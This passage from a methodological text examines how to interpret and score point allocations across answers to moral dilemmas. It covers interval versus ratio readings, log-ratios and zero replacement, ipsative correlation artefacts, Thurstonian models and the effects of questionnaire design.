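Our respondent gave 6 points to reporting and 3 to saying nothing, so the estimate is 6/9, or 0.67. But with only nine votes, someone with no preference between the two would give reporting at least 6 about one time in four. Collewet and Koster note that researchers rarely treat points as votes, probably because doing so turns a detailed answer back into a crude one.

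To treat points as strength of preference, a researcher has to choose between differences and ratios. Interval theory takes differences in points as proportional to differences in value, which gives the regression

$$q_j - q_k = \beta(X_j - X_k) + \varepsilon$$

Ratio theory says that $q_j/q_k = V_j/V_k$, so the researcher works with logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{q_j}{q_k} = \ln V_j - \ln V_k + \varepsilon$$

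Interval theory and ratio theory both usually include the assumption that a comparison depends only on the attributes that differ between the two alternatives. The attributes then add up under interval theory and multiply under ratio theory. Most of the health studies in which people allocated livers or budgets use differences, often with no stated assumption about how respondents think.

The choice between differences and log ratios matters even for 6-3-1-0. Measured by differences, the gap between reporting and saying nothing (3 points) is larger than the gap between saying nothing and the private request (2 points). Measured by log ratios, it is smaller (0.69 against 1.10), because 6 is twice 3 but 3 is three times 1. The same answers therefore support opposite claims about which gap is larger. Log ratios also can't be calculated for seeking advice, which received no points, because the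 logarithm of zero is undefined.

A third approach asks people outright for the probability that they would choose each alternative. Economists have used it to study political candidates, jobs and migration. The rationale is that a scenario leaves facts out. Our dilemma doesn't give the size of the false claim or say whether the colleague has done it before, so a respondent might think that reporting would turn out best in 60% of the ways those facts could go. With a standard assumption about how the unknowns vary, the shares become

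$$s_j = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

and the log ratio of two shares equals the difference between two values. If this is what people are doing, a fuller description of the case should make them concentrate their points.

Collewet and Koster then ask why anybody would spread points at all. As the comparison with quadratic voting showed, someone who values every point on an answer equally should put the whole pool on their favourite. Two changes to what the person maximizes avoid this:

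$$U = \sum_j \left(q_jV_j - \tfrac{1}{2}q_j^2\right) \qquad\text{or}\qquad U = \sum_j q_jV_j - \sum_j q_j \ln q_j$$

In the first, each further point on an answer adds less than the one before, and the best allocation follows interval theory. The second adds an entropy bonus for spreading points and leads to the same log-ratio equation as stated probabilities. That is convenient for estimation, but it means we can't tell from a good fit whether people spread their points because they lack facts or because they like variety. Ratio theory also gives this equation when the values are on a log scale.

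The two versions predict different effects from enlarging the pool. In the quadratic version, extra points are split equally among all the answers. If the values stay fixed, doubling the pool from 10 to 20 would turn 6-3-1-0 into 8.5-5.5-3.5-2.5. In the entropy version, each answer's points would double, giving 12-6-2-0. Most scoring divides the points by the size of the pool, which puts the two pools on one scale only in the entropy version.

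Some evidence suggests that people can express strength of preference with numbers. Hauser and Shugan (1980), in *Intensity Measures of Consumer Preference*, developed tests to identify which theory a respondent's answers fit and tried them in research on new telecommunications devices. Most consumers seemed able to judge intensity, and estimates that used it did better on several criteria than estimates from order alone. But according to *On Statistical Testing for Intransitivity in Multiattribute Consumer Preference Surveys*, when researchers test each respondent first and then pick the matching analysis, the tests in one of the more popular schemes often bias later estimates. Judging how much worse one wrong is than another is also probably harder than saying how much more one wants a certain telephone.

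### Budgets that miss the ideal

If an allocation describes what someone wants, it should also help us predict how they judge allocations that differ from it. Each of Collewet and Koster's two versions implies a precise prediction. In the quadratic version, the loss from a non-ideal allocation is half its squared straight-line distance from the ideal. In the entropy version, the loss is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory that depends on proportional changes.

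*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) happened to test both kinds of measure. Members of an Israeli internet panel gave their ideal division of a public budget, for instance among defence, education and health. They then saw pairs of budgets that differed from this ideal and chose one from each pair. They divided public money, not support for answers to a dilemma. The body of the paper reports 5,162 completed polls, of which 3,239 passed the attention checks (the abstract gives smaller totals).

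The researchers compared five models, and their example shows how easily the models give different results. In it, a person's ideal budget is 50-30-20, and the budgets on offer are 41-30-29, 43-40-17 and 43-26-31.

| Model | What it measures | Budget it favours |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ distance | Sum of the departures from the ideal | 41-30-29 |
| $\ell_2$ distance | Straight-line distance, so large departures count extra | 43-40-17 |
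| Leontief | The worst-funded issue, as a proportion of its ideal | 43-26-31 |
| Kullback-Leibler | Proportional changes, weighted by the ideal | 43-40-17 |
| Cosine similarity | The angle between the two budgets | 43-40-17 |

Each main poll compared two models using ten pairs of four-issue budgets on which they disagreed. Cosine similarity and Kullback-Leibler each beat the other three models and nearly tied with each other. In the poll between them, 11 people's choices always matched cosine similarity and 10 people's always matched Kullback-Leibler. Against $\ell_2$, Kullback-Leibler won by 13 people to 1. This favours the log-ratio view of points over plain differences, though only loosely, because the polls used the divergence from the ideal to the actual budget, while the entropy model implies the reverse.

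No model described most people. In the poll that compared Kullback-Leibler with $\ell_2$, 46 of the 60 participants followed neither consistently. Over all ten polls, 42% of participants matched the same model on every pair. Only about 1 in 500 would do so by guessing, so people were not answering at random. Allowing one mismatch in ten answers added only about another tenth of the sample. The researchers chose pairs on which the models disagreed strongly, so the models might do better on ordinary comparisons.

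When one budget was at least as close to a participant's ideal on every issue and closer on some, 66 of 87 participants chose the closer budget every time, and another 13 did so in nine cases out of ten. Points seem to show reliably which direction is an improvement, but they are much less informative about how large the improvement is.

One reason is that people care where a change happens. If only the size of a change mattered, people would choose the same way when the same departures from their ideal were moved to different issues, but only 8 of 73 participants did so consistently. Few people treated increases and cuts symmetrically either. One possible explanation is that people feel a cut more when the original amount is small. To check, Amster and colleagues found 31 people who had given two issues the same amount. For example, someone with an ideal of 40-30-30 might choose between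 40-15-45 and 40-45-15. If people cared equally about changes to issues they had given equal amounts, their answers should have split roughly evenly, but 13 of the 31 favoured the same issue in all ten comparisons.

We therefore can't safely assume that a one-point difference means the same thing everywhere. Take a 100-point version of our respondent's answer, 60-30-10-0. Moving 5 points to "say nothing" is equally bad under $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ whether they come from reporting or from the private request. Under the Kullback-Leibler model, taking them from the private request is almost four times as bad, because the private request loses half its points. Even a correct formula for the effect of an option's starting points wouldn't account for someone who minds losing a point on fairness more than losing one on caution when both start with the same number of points.

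The best-fitting model may also depend on the subject. In a smaller three-issue comparison, most of the consistent participants followed Kullback-Leibler for national budgets and $\ell_2$ for municipal ones. Researchers would therefore need to test a formula from budget studies again before applying it to moral dilemmas. Until then, they can analyse the allocations with both differences and log ratios, and rely on the conclusions that hold in both analyses.

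### Equal pools and equal say

A fixed pool looks fair because everybody gets the same number of points. Leicht (2023) makes this argument for moral theories instead of survey respondents in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*. The paper is about moral uncertainty, where someone has to act without knowing which moral theory is true. A popular proposal is to multiply each theory's score for an action by how likely one thinks the theory is to be true (one's credence in it), add up the results and take the action with the highest total.

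The trouble is that theories don't share a unit. One may count broken duties and another years of healthy life, and a theory that comes with enormous numbers could settle every decision. Leicht's remedy is to rescale the scores so that every theory has the same sum $s$ to distribute. If a theory's own score for option $x$ is $c_x$, which can't be negative, the new score is

$$C_x = c_x \cdot \frac{s}{\sum_i c_i}$$

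The model is a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to one's credence in it. Leicht argues that once the sums are equal, only credence determines how many votes a theory gets.

This scheme records confidence separately from points, which a survey respondent can't do with a single pool. Half credence in a theory that scores two answers 10-0 and half in one that scores them 0-10 gives a total of 5-5, and so does full credence in a theory that scores them 5-5. The two respondents in the two-duties case differ in this way, and the difference is lost only when the scores are added up.

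The most serious objection is that equal sums don't produce equal influence. Leicht takes this objection from MacAskill and colleagues and illustrates it with two theories and four options. The last column here adds the average at equal credence to Leicht's example.

| Option | Theory X | Theory Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 33 | 17 |
| b | 1 | 32 | 16.5 |
| c | 1 | 32 | 16.5 |
| d | 97 | 3 | 50 |

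Theory X favours only option d, and theory Y opposes only that option about as clearly. Y's points go to the three options it accepts, so none of them gets far ahead. Option d therefore wins easily, and would lose only if credence in Y exceeded 76%.

Leicht has two replies. First, if d is too expensive or otherwise impossible, X has almost no influence over the choice among the remaining options, whereas Y still has a good deal. Second, a theory that strongly favors one option arguably should have more influence over a single choice than one that rates several options as acceptable. The first reply is fair but covers only some decisions. The second underrates Y, which gives priority to avoiding d. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalize the spread of each theory's scores. With these numbers, option a then wins by a very small margin, which seems closer to what equal say should mean when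 two theories are this opposed.

When every theory gets the same number of points, how it divides them also depends on where its zero lies. Leicht compares a world of a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each to a world of a hundred people with 101 each. A theory that ranks worlds by average well-being splits 100 points almost evenly between them, 49.75 to 50.25, and Leicht takes this to show that little is at stake for the theory. If we count well-being from 100 instead of from 0, the scores become 0 and 1, and the same theory puts all its points on the smaller world. Leicht lets a theory with an arbitrary zero set it in a way that expresses the theory's stakes, but then the choice of zero expresses what the fixed sum was supposed to express.

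The influence problem also arises with people. Suppose that three respondents find every answer acceptable except saying nothing and spread their points evenly over the other three, while a fourth respondent puts all 10 on saying nothing. The four answers then tie at 10 points each, so one respondent has offset the other three. If those three had agreed to put all their points on the private request, it would have won by 30 points to 10. Leicht can dismiss such tactics because theories can't act strategically, but people can. Amster and colleagues point out that averaging people's ideal budgets gives them strong incentives to misreport what they want.

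What a point stands for also depends on how the survey divides the options. If it replaces "tell a lie" with "lie today" and "lie tomorrow", supporters of lying have to split their points between two answers. Leicht's solution is to deduct only half a point from the pool for each point given to a half-option. This requires someone to decide how much of the range of possible actions each answer covers, which is easy for "lie today" and "lie tomorrow" but much harder for a private request and anonymous advice.

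### Questions that separate the readings

The simplest way to know what a point means is to define it in the instructions. A researcher could ask for "the number of times out of ten that you would do each of these", or for "your chances out of ten that each answer is the right one". A third version could tell people to give twice the points to an answer that is twice as good. Randomly assigning people to these versions or to one with no definition would show which definition comes closest to what people do by default. But if all the versions produced similar allocations, we wouldn't know whether the definitions lead to the same answers or people had ignored the wording.

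Follow-up questions can then test individual respondents. For someone who answered 6-3-1-0, useful ones would be:

- Is the gap between your first and second choices larger than the gap between your second and third? Yes fits differences, and no fits ratios.
- How would you divide 20 points? An answer near 12-6-2-0 fits ratios, and a flatter one fits the quadratic model.
- What would you do if this happened tomorrow, and in how many of ten similar cases would you do the same? Ten out of ten counts against the chance reading.
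- The claim was for £40 and it was the first time. How would you divide the points now? A large shift suggests that the respondent was allowing for missing facts.
- Could an argument about right and wrong change your division, with the facts as they are? Someone who is unsure which duty applies should say yes, and someone who is certain that the duties balance should say no.
- Should ten offices handle such cases in these proportions, or should all ten do what you put first? Only the compromise reading favours the proportions.

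These questions should come after the last dilemma. A respondent who has just explained that 6 points meant 60% confidence will probably use the points that way from then on, even if they used them differently before.

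## What a fixed total does to the scores

Suppose two people rate the four answers to a dilemma one at a time, with no limit on the total. Ann gives them 10, 6, 4 and 0, and Ben gives them 5, 3, 2 and 0. If they then divide 10 points in proportion to their ratings, Ann halves her numbers, Ben keeps his, and both give 5, 3, 2 and 0. Because the two allocations are identical, nobody can work out from them how much more strongly Ann feels.

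In a larger group, the fixed total also creates negative correlations between the scores, which a researcher can easily mistake for facts about people's values.

### Correlations that come from the total

Let $p_1, \dots, p_k$ be a person's scores on $k$ values, which add up to the same constant for everyone. The covariance of two scores measures how far they rise and fall together, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A constant never rises or falls, so its covariance with any score is zero:

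$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)=\mathrm{Cov}\Big(p_i,\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j\Big)=0$$

Every row of the covariance matrix therefore sums to zero. Each row includes the covariance of $p_i$ with itself, which is its variance, and moving that to the other side gives

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)=-\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

Any value on which people differ must therefore have a negative covariance with at least one other value. If all $k$ scores have the same variance, the average correlation between them is

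$$\bar r=-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

That is −1 for two values, −1/3 for four, −0.2 for the six in the Study of Values and about −0.03 for thirty. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, credit the basic results to work by Clemans in 1966. (IRT is item response theory, a family of models that infer a person's traits from their answers.)

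A fixed total can make the scores for two values correlate negatively even when the values are unrelated or people nearly always hold them together. The simplest way to make scores add up to a constant is to subtract each person's average rating from all their ratings. If four ratings have equal variances, this subtraction makes every pair correlate at −1/3, whether the pairs all correlated at 0.8 or at 0 beforehand.

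The results of the online values test by Chen and colleagues come close to the formula. Respondents divided 100 points among four statements 40 times, with each statement representing one of four broad values. The six correlations between the raw scores for these values average −0.33.

Self-transcendence (concern for other people's welfare) correlates at −0.60 with self-enhancement (pursuing one's own success), and conservation correlates at −0.59 with openness to change. Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which the test follows, treats both pairs as opposites. Both correlations are well below −1/3, so they give the theory some support. Self-transcendence and conservation correlate at −0.01, which is close to zero but well above what the fixed total alone would produce. A researcher who wants to claim that two values oppose each other should therefore compare their correlation with $-1/(k-1)$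 instead of zero. This comparison is only a rough guide if some scores vary much more than others.

The total also constrains how the scores relate to anything outside the test. For any outside measure $z$, such as how much people give to charity,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,z)=0$$

If people with higher care scores tend to donate more, people with higher scores on some other value must tend to donate less, even if all four values make people generous.

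Brown and Maydeu-Olivares show how this could mislead an employer. They used the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire, a commercial test of 16 traits for sales and service staff. In each of its 32 sets of four statements, people pick the one most like them and the one least like them. The traditional scoring gives 2 points for "most", 0 for "least" and 1 for each of the other two, so everyone gets the same total even though they don't divide points themselves. People also rate every statement from 1 to 5.

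The researchers compared the scores of 219 call-centre operators with their performance bonuses. With ratings, every significant correlation was positive. With the traditional scoring of the choices, flexibility correlated with the bonus at −0.21 and persuasiveness at −0.14, both significant, so an employer who relied on those results might have turned away flexible applicants.

### Factors and reliability

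Researchers use factor analysis to find a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between many scores. The usual maximum-likelihood version requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible with a fixed total because each score equals the total minus all the others. Dropping one score makes the calculation possible but doesn't remove the negative covariances that the fixed total creates among the rest.

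Principal components analysis, a simpler related method, doesn't need the inverse, but it tends to produce components that contrast some traits with others. When Brown and Maydeu-Olivares applied it to the ratings of 610 people, they named the components conscientiousness, dominance, agreeableness, and adaptability and dynamism. The traditional scores from the same people's choices gave "conscientiousness versus creativity" and "drive versus agreeableness". Someone who analyses four moral values this way could easily find a dimension of fairness versus loyalty and mistake it for the structure of morality.

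A fixed total also complicates reliability estimates. Coefficient alpha, the most common one, measures how well the answers that stand for the same value agree. Our respondent from the earlier dilemmas gave care 1 point for the expense claim and 5 for the exam mark. Alpha counts that as inconsistency, but the respondent may have weighed care the same way both times and given it different scores because the competing values differed. Alpha also assumes that an error in one score doesn't affect the others, but when the total is fixed, a point given to loyalty by mistake is taken from another value.

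Researchers disagree about whether the resulting error makes alpha too low or too high. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite Baron, who argued that alpha is too low for tests of many traits, and Johnson, Wood and Blinkhorn, who argued that it is too high. On the customer-contact test, the median alpha was 0.72 for the traditional scores and 0.84 for the ratings, but the difference doesn't settle the question because nobody knows the true reliability of the choices.

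### Adding or removing an answer

An answer's share depends on which other answers are on the list, so it can change even when the respondent's opinion of that answer stays the same. If the expense-claim dilemma no longer offered "say nothing", and our respondent kept the other answers in the same proportions, 6 to 1 to 0, the share of reporting would rise from 0.6 to 0.86. If the researcher instead kept all four answers and added a fifth that the respondent liked as much as reporting, the share of reporting would fall to 0.375.

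Correlations between shares can even change sign when a researcher drops some values and rescales the rest. Suppose three people each divide 10 points among fairness, loyalty, care and caution. They give fairness 2, 3 and 4 points and loyalty 1, 2 and 3 points, so fairness and loyalty have a correlation of +1. If the researcher drops care and caution and rescales the remaining shares to add up to 1, the fairness shares become 0.67, 0.60 and 0.57, the loyalty shares become 0.33, 0.40 and 0.43, and the correlation becomes −1.

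The three people's ratios of fairness to loyalty, however, stay at 2, 1.5 and 1.33 after the change, which is the reason to analyse ratios instead of shares. Analysing ratios assumes that people keep them when the list changes, which is doubtful if the new answer closely resembles an old one.

### Log-ratios and the problem of zeros

Ratios are awkward to analyse directly because they can't go below zero and can be extremely large. In 1982 the statistician John Aitchison proposed taking their logarithms, mainly for sciences such as geology, where researchers study the percentages of different minerals in a rock. The log-ratio of answers $i$ and $k$ is

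$$y_{ik}=\ln\frac{q_i}{q_k}=\ln q_i-\ln q_k$$

The log-ratio of answer $i$ to answer $k$ is 0 when the two get equal points, positive when $i$ gets more and negative when $k$ gets more. With four answers, three log-ratios contain all the information in the allocation. For the exam-mark allocation of 2-1-5-2, with the cautious answer as the reference, they are $\ln(2/2)=0$ for fairness, $\ln(1/2)=-0.69$ for loyalty and $\ln(5/2)=0.92$ for care. Subtracting one of these from another gives the remaining log-ratios, so fairness against care is $0-0.92=-0.92$.

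Log-ratios also give a different way to average over dilemmas. Fairness got six times as many points as care for the expense claim and 0.4 times as many for the exam mark. The log-ratios are 1.79 and −0.92, and their average of 0.44 corresponds to a ratio of 1.55. The average shares, 0.4 for fairness and 0.3 for care, give a ratio of 1.33. Neither ratio is the correct one. They differ because a sixfold lead in one dilemma exactly cancels a sixfold deficit in another when log-ratios are averaged, while the average of shares depends on the number of points involved.

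The main practical obstacle is that zero has no logarithm. The standard remedy is to replace each zero with a small number $\delta$ and reduce the other answers slightly so that the total stays the same. With $m$ zeros in a pool of $Q$ points, every non-zero answer becomes

$$q_j' = q_j\left(1-\frac{m\delta}{Q}\right)$$

For 6-3-1-0 and $\delta=0.5$, this gives 5.7, 2.85, 0.95 and 0.5. The ratios among the first three answers don't change, but every comparison with the fourth now depends on the choice of $\delta$.

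| Number that replaces zero | Reporting against advice | Saying nothing against advice | Reporting against saying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.08 | 3.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | 1.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.11 | 0.69 |

The size of the pool also affects the log-ratios. If our respondent had divided 100 points 60-30-10-0, replacing the zero with the same 0.5 would give a log-ratio of reporting to advice of 4.78 instead of 2.43, although the shares are identical.

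In geology, a zero usually means that the instrument missed a small amount, so it makes sense to replace the zero with a small number. Geology studies have recommended 0.55 or 0.65 of the smallest amount the instrument can detect. In a survey, someone who feels slightly positive about an answer may likewise round it down to zero. But someone may also give "say nothing" a zero because they think saying nothing would be plainly wrong, and then any positive number misrepresents them. Brown (2016), in *Thurstonian Scaling of Compositional Questionnaire Data*, suggests that software could refuse zeros when the pool of points is large. That would simplify the analysis but force people to support answers they reject. It is probably better to allow zeros, try several replacements and report whether the conclusions change.

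Log-ratios don't distinguish Ann from Ben, because her ratings of 10, 6 and 4 have the same ratios as his 5, 3 and 2. To compare how strongly the two hold a value, a researcher needs more dilemmas and a model that connects those dilemmas.

### Brown's model for divided points

Brown built such a model for questionnaires in which people divide points among statements. It describes how a person's feelings lead to the points they give each statement.

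Like ratio theory, the model assumes that the ratio of two answers' points equals the ratio of the psychological values, $v_i$ and $v_k$, that the person attaches to them. If the utility of an answer is $t_i=\ln v_i$, each log-ratio is a difference between two utilities:

$$\ln\frac{q_i}{q_k}=t_i-t_k$$

The term "utility" comes from Thurstone. Brown's next step connects the utility of an answer to the trait that the answer measures. For an answer that stands for value $a$,

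$$t_i=\mu_i+\lambda_i\eta_a+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average appeal of the answer, $\eta_a$ is how strongly the person holds value $a$, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects this person's view of this answer. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how much the appeal of the answer increases as the person holds the value more strongly. If answer $k$ stands for value $b$, the full equation is

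$$\ln\frac{q_i}{q_k}=(\mu_i-\mu_k)+\lambda_i\eta_a-\lambda_k\eta_b+\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_k$$

The averages correct for some options being more popular than others, a correction Allport and Vernon made by hand in the Study of Values. If nearly everyone likes the private request, it gets a high $\mu$, so people don't get a high care score just for liking it as much as most people do. The researcher estimates the averages, loadings and error variances from the log-ratios of the whole sample, then uses them to estimate each person's traits.

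Brown first tested the method on simulated data from an imaginary test that measured four traits with three sets of four statements. He generated 1,000 samples of 300 people and 1,000 samples of 1,000 people. Even in the smaller samples, the average estimates were within 4% of the true values. But Brown fed the exact differences between utilities into the model, without first turning them into whole points. The simulation therefore shows that the equations work when the model is true, but not how much rounding and zeros would harm the estimates.

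The second test used 317 psychology students at a British university. For each of 20 sets of three statements about their personality, they divided 15 points according to how true each statement was of them. Just before dividing the points, they rated the same three statements on a five-point scale. On average, 4.7% of the divided responses were zeros. Brown tried replacing the zeros with values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.5 because it brought the allocations closest to what the ratings implied.

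| Trait | Reliability, ratings | Reliability, points | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Extraversion | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Openness | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

We would expect five ipsative scores to have an average correlation of about −0.25. The trait correlations estimated by Brown's model average almost exactly zero, and those from the ratings average 0.06. The model therefore seems to have removed the negative correlations that the fixed total creates, though some pairs of traits still differed between the points and the ratings. For example, openness and conscientiousness correlated at 0.03 in the ratings and −0.25 in the points.

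This is good evidence, but the design favoured agreement between ratings and points. Students who had just rated three statements 5, 3 and 2 could reuse those numbers as points, which would make the two match more closely than they otherwise would. The questionnaire also included statements that count against a trait, such as "I leave a mess in my room", and these matter a great deal.

### How levels can return from differences

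How strongly someone holds a value cannot be learned from their answer to a single dilemma, because the answer contains only differences between utilities. Doubling all of someone's psychological values adds $\ln 2$ to every utility and leaves those differences unchanged.

Several dilemmas can supply the missing information if their loadings differ. In a simplified example without averages or errors, Ann's levels of fairness and loyalty are both 2, and Ben's are both 0. In one dilemma, the fair and loyal answers each have a loading of 1. The log-ratio is $\eta_F-\eta_L$, which is 0 for both people, so both give the two answers equal points. In another dilemma, the loyal answer has a loading of only 0.5, so the log-ratio is $\eta_F-0.5\eta_L$. This is still 0 for Ben but 1 for Ann, who gives the fair answer about 2.7 times as many points as the loyal one. Subtracting Ann's first log-ratio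 from her second leaves half her loyalty level, so doubling the difference gives the full level of 2.

If that loading had been 0.9 instead of 0.5, the subtraction would leave only a tenth of Ann's loyalty. The researcher would have to multiply the result by ten to recover her loyalty, which would also multiply any error in the log-ratios by ten. If both answers in the other dilemma had loadings of 0.5, its log-ratio would be exactly half the first one and would add no information about levels.

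Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, states the general condition. Let $\Lambda$ be the matrix of loadings, with a column for each value, and let $A$ be the matrix that takes differences within each dilemma. The levels can be recovered if the columns of $A\Lambda$ are independent. They aren't independent if all the answers within each dilemma have equal loadings, or if each value has the same loading in every dilemma. Test writers normally try to write items that measure a trait equally well, which conflicts with this condition.

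An answer with a negative loading is much more useful. Suppose a dilemma offers "tell the rest of the office about it", which appeals less to people the more they value loyalty. If this answer has a loading of −1 on loyalty, the log-ratio of the fair answer to it directly measures the sum of the two values, $\eta_F+\eta_L$, which is 4 for Ann and 0 for Ben.

Unequal loadings are only one of the things that Brown's model needs in order to give normative scores, meaning scores that researchers can compare between people. For moral dilemmas, the others are:

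- People divide their points in proportion to how much they value the answers, and don't just use the numbers to show an order.
- The utility of an answer rises in a straight line with the value behind it, and the remaining influences on different answers are unrelated. If "say nothing" and the private request both appeal to people who pity the sick parent, and the key ignores this, the assumption fails.
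- Zeros are rare enough that replacing them doesn't drive the results.
- There are several dilemmas for each value and enough respondents to estimate the loadings. Brown's smaller simulated samples had 300 people, many more than the number of language models in a typical comparison.

Brown's model failed on the values test by Chen and colleagues, in which all 32 statements described values in positive terms. When the researchers fitted the model, the software warned that the model might not be identified, meaning that different sets of estimates could fit the data equally well. A second estimation method did not converge either.

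Chen and colleagues then proposed a simpler model that sets every loading to 1 and makes each person's four trait scores add up to zero. It worked without trouble and gave reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores are ipsative again. In their simulations, the new model nearly always reached a solution, while Brown's often didn't. Those simulations can't show which model is better in general, because they used data generated with equal loadings, and Brown's model can't work under that condition.

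### The dispute over comparing people

Critics have long held that ipsative scores can't be used to compare people. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares recount an example from Hicks (1970), in which scientists score low on aesthetic values on average only because they score so high on theoretical ones, though they may care about beauty as much as anyone else. Similarly, the law students whose high political scores Allport and Vernon reported may have valued power more than other people did, or they may have valued everything else less.

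Brown and Maydeu-Olivares agree that the scores have these problems, but they blame the practice of adding up comparative answers as if each one were an absolute rating, not the format itself. A model for choices, similar to the one for divided points, should give normative scores from the same answers.

Their results for the 610 people who took the customer-contact test partly support this. The average of each person's 16 standardized scores ranged from −1.56 to 1.44 for ratings but only from −0.13 to 0.12 for traditionally scored choices. The new scoring widened the range for choices to between −1.22 and 1.03, so people could again be high or low on nearly everything. All the significant correlations with the bonus were now positive.

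The improvement was much smaller for individual traits. The median correlation between scores from the choices and scores from the ratings was 0.68 with the traditional method and 0.70 with the new one. An employer who only wanted to rank applicants on one trait would have gained little from the new method. Because the test measured 16 traits, the average ipsative correlation was only −0.07, so there was less distortion to remove than in a test of four values.

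Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019), in *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*, examined shorter tests by simulating 2,000 people who ranked statements in sets of three rather than dividing points. In one condition, the true traits were unrelated, all the loadings were positive and each trait appeared in 27 sets. The estimated traits still correlated at about −0.38 with three traits and −0.19 with five. Correlations between fully ipsative scores would average −0.5 and −0.25, so the Thurstonian IRT model had removed only about a quarter of the distortion. The distortion disappeared when half of the loadings were negative, and also when there were 30 traits, even if all the loadings were positive.

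Bürkner and colleagues point out that negative loadings aren't an easy solution. Test writers often use comparisons to keep people from presenting themselves too favourably, and this requires answers that sound equally good. Okada and colleagues used matched pairs of this kind with language models. An answer that counts against a value usually sounds worse than the others. In our example, hardly anyone who wants to look decent would give points to telling the whole office.

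In *Investigating the Normativity of Trait Estimates From Multidimensional Forced-Choice Data*, Frick, Brown and Wetzel (2023) reply that comparisons have reduced faking in groups of people even when some statements counted against a trait. But their simulations largely confirm the statistical problem. They gave the model the true loadings, so it only had to estimate people's traits from their rankings. With some negative loadings, the average error was 0.28 standard deviations. It rose to 0.39 when all the loadings were positive, and to 0.47 when the traits were also positively correlated, as many virtues probably are.

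The errors were mostly in how high a person's traits were overall. For the difference between two of a person's traits, the average error was about 0.39 with or without negative loadings. For sums of traits, it was 0.40 with negative loadings and 0.64 without them. Ratings did better than either kind of comparison, with an average error of 0.17 for single traits. However, the simulated people gave honest ratings, so this result leaves out the biases that forced choices are supposed to prevent.

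Point allocations contain more detail than rankings, so their errors might be smaller. But the condition on the loadings is the same, and Chen and colleagues' test failed with 100 points to divide. The defenders are right that much of the trouble comes from the scoring, and that a suitable model can recover levels from a long test with varied answers. For a questionnaire about four values whose answers all sound reasonable, the critics are closer to the truth, because the answers contain very little information about levels.

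*Scoring Methods for Ordinal Multidimensional Forced-Choice Items* proposes scores that preserve only the order of a person's preferences or only their ratios. It also proposes an index of how inconsistent each person's answers are.

A researcher can use ipsative scores to tell whether Ann puts fairness further ahead of loyalty than Ben does, because this compares the gap between the two values in each person. It is harder to tell whether Ann values fairness more than Ben does. One of Chen and colleagues' respondents had scores of −0.08, 0.16, −0.21 and 0.13 on the four values, all close to the personal average of zero. This respondent puts no value far ahead of the rest, but may be passionate about all four or indifferent to them all.

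## How the design of the task changes people's allocations

Two people with the same opinions can give different allocations because they filled in different questionnaires. Whoever writes the questionnaire decides how many points there are, how many answers to list, whether an answer may get nothing, whether the screen keeps a running total and which answer comes first. Researchers have often studied what happens when they split or group the options, but there is very little evidence on the effects of the number of points or the order of the answers. Almost all of the evidence on these design choices comes from people weighing the features of products, budgets and health policies, and none of it comes from people dividing points among moral answers.

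### Points against ratings

A designer first has to decide whether to ask people to divide points at all. In *Judging relative importance* (1997), Doyle, Green and Bottomley compared two ways of measuring how important each attribute of an option, such as its price, is to someone. People either rated each attribute in turn or divided a budget of points, typically 100, among all of them. The two methods produced very different sets of weights, even though they look like minor variants of each other.

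According to *Elicitation and context effects in judgments* (1999), a person's ratings, sorted from largest to smallest, fall in a nearly straight line, while their point allocations fall steeply at first and then level off. In an invented example, someone might rate four answers 10, 8, 6 and 4, which rescales to 36, 29, 21 and 14 out of 100, but divide 100 points among the same answers as 50, 25, 15 and 10. The steep-then-level pattern also appears in problems that naturally have a fixed sum, such as dividing a budget, so it probably comes from the fixed sum rather than the wording of the question.

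Our respondent's 6-3-1-0 has this shape, so the format may have widened reporting's lead over saying nothing. Ratings aren't a neutral baseline either, because each method has its own consistent bias in the model that Doyle and colleagues used to predict their results.

Points also gave less consistent results than ratings when people repeated the task. In *Testing the reliability of weight elicitation methods*, Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000) collected two sets of weights from each person and applied both to simulated alternatives. The same alternative ranked first under both sets 88% of the time with ratings and 74% with points. People also preferred rating.

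Ratings can be consistent without being informative. Someone who rates everything 8 or 9 has nearly equal weights both times, so the same alternative will tend to win whatever they really think. Later experiments in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2013) avoided this problem by using a task with correct answers. People judged the lengths of lines in bar charts, either by rating each one or by dividing 100 points among them. Individuals were more accurate with ratings, and different people's ratings agreed more closely. When the researchers averaged people's judgments, however, the two methods were equally accurate.

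They also tried to correct the answers for each method's known bias. This improved the ratings but not the point allocations, so it would be unwise to rely on a formula to remove the bias from allocations.

These results favour ratings for describing one person and don't favour either method for describing a group. It is hard to say how far they apply to moral dilemmas, because the length of a line doesn't depend on the lines next to it, whereas how much someone supports reporting a colleague depends partly on the alternatives. Points may suit such judgments better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

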